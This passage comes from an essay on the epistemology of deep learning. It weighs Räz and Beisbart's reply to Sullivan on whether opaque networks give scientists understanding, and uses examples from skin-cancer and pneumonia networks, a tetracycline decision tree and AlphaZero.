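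Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this depends on what "understanding" means. They accept that scientists can gain some understanding, in a weak sense, from a network they don't understand, but they think this makes Sullivan's claim modest. In the stronger sense, understanding why something happens requires an explanation, and scientists cannot get one from a network if they don't know how it reaches its answers. The skin cancer network may confirm that photographs contain enough information to identify cancers, but a dermatologist cannot learn from a correct label which features matter or why.

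Zech and colleagues' study of pneumonia networks supports this reply. Radiologists had excellent evidence that chest X-rays show signs of pneumonia, and that seemed enough to link the networks to the disease. But the networks were partly detecting which hospital an X-ray came from, so the evidence was about image features they were not relying on. Researchers had to learn something about how the networks worked before they could tell which link needed evidence.

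Sullivan is still right that reading a model is not enough. Someone who knows every step of a tree that has learned the tetracycline rule still needs pharmacology to learn that the drug can discolor children's teeth. Chess is unusual because its rules fully define the subject of AlphaZero's moves, so a grandmaster can check whether one of its ideas is sound on the board. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a network trained on proteins has to test it in the laboratory.
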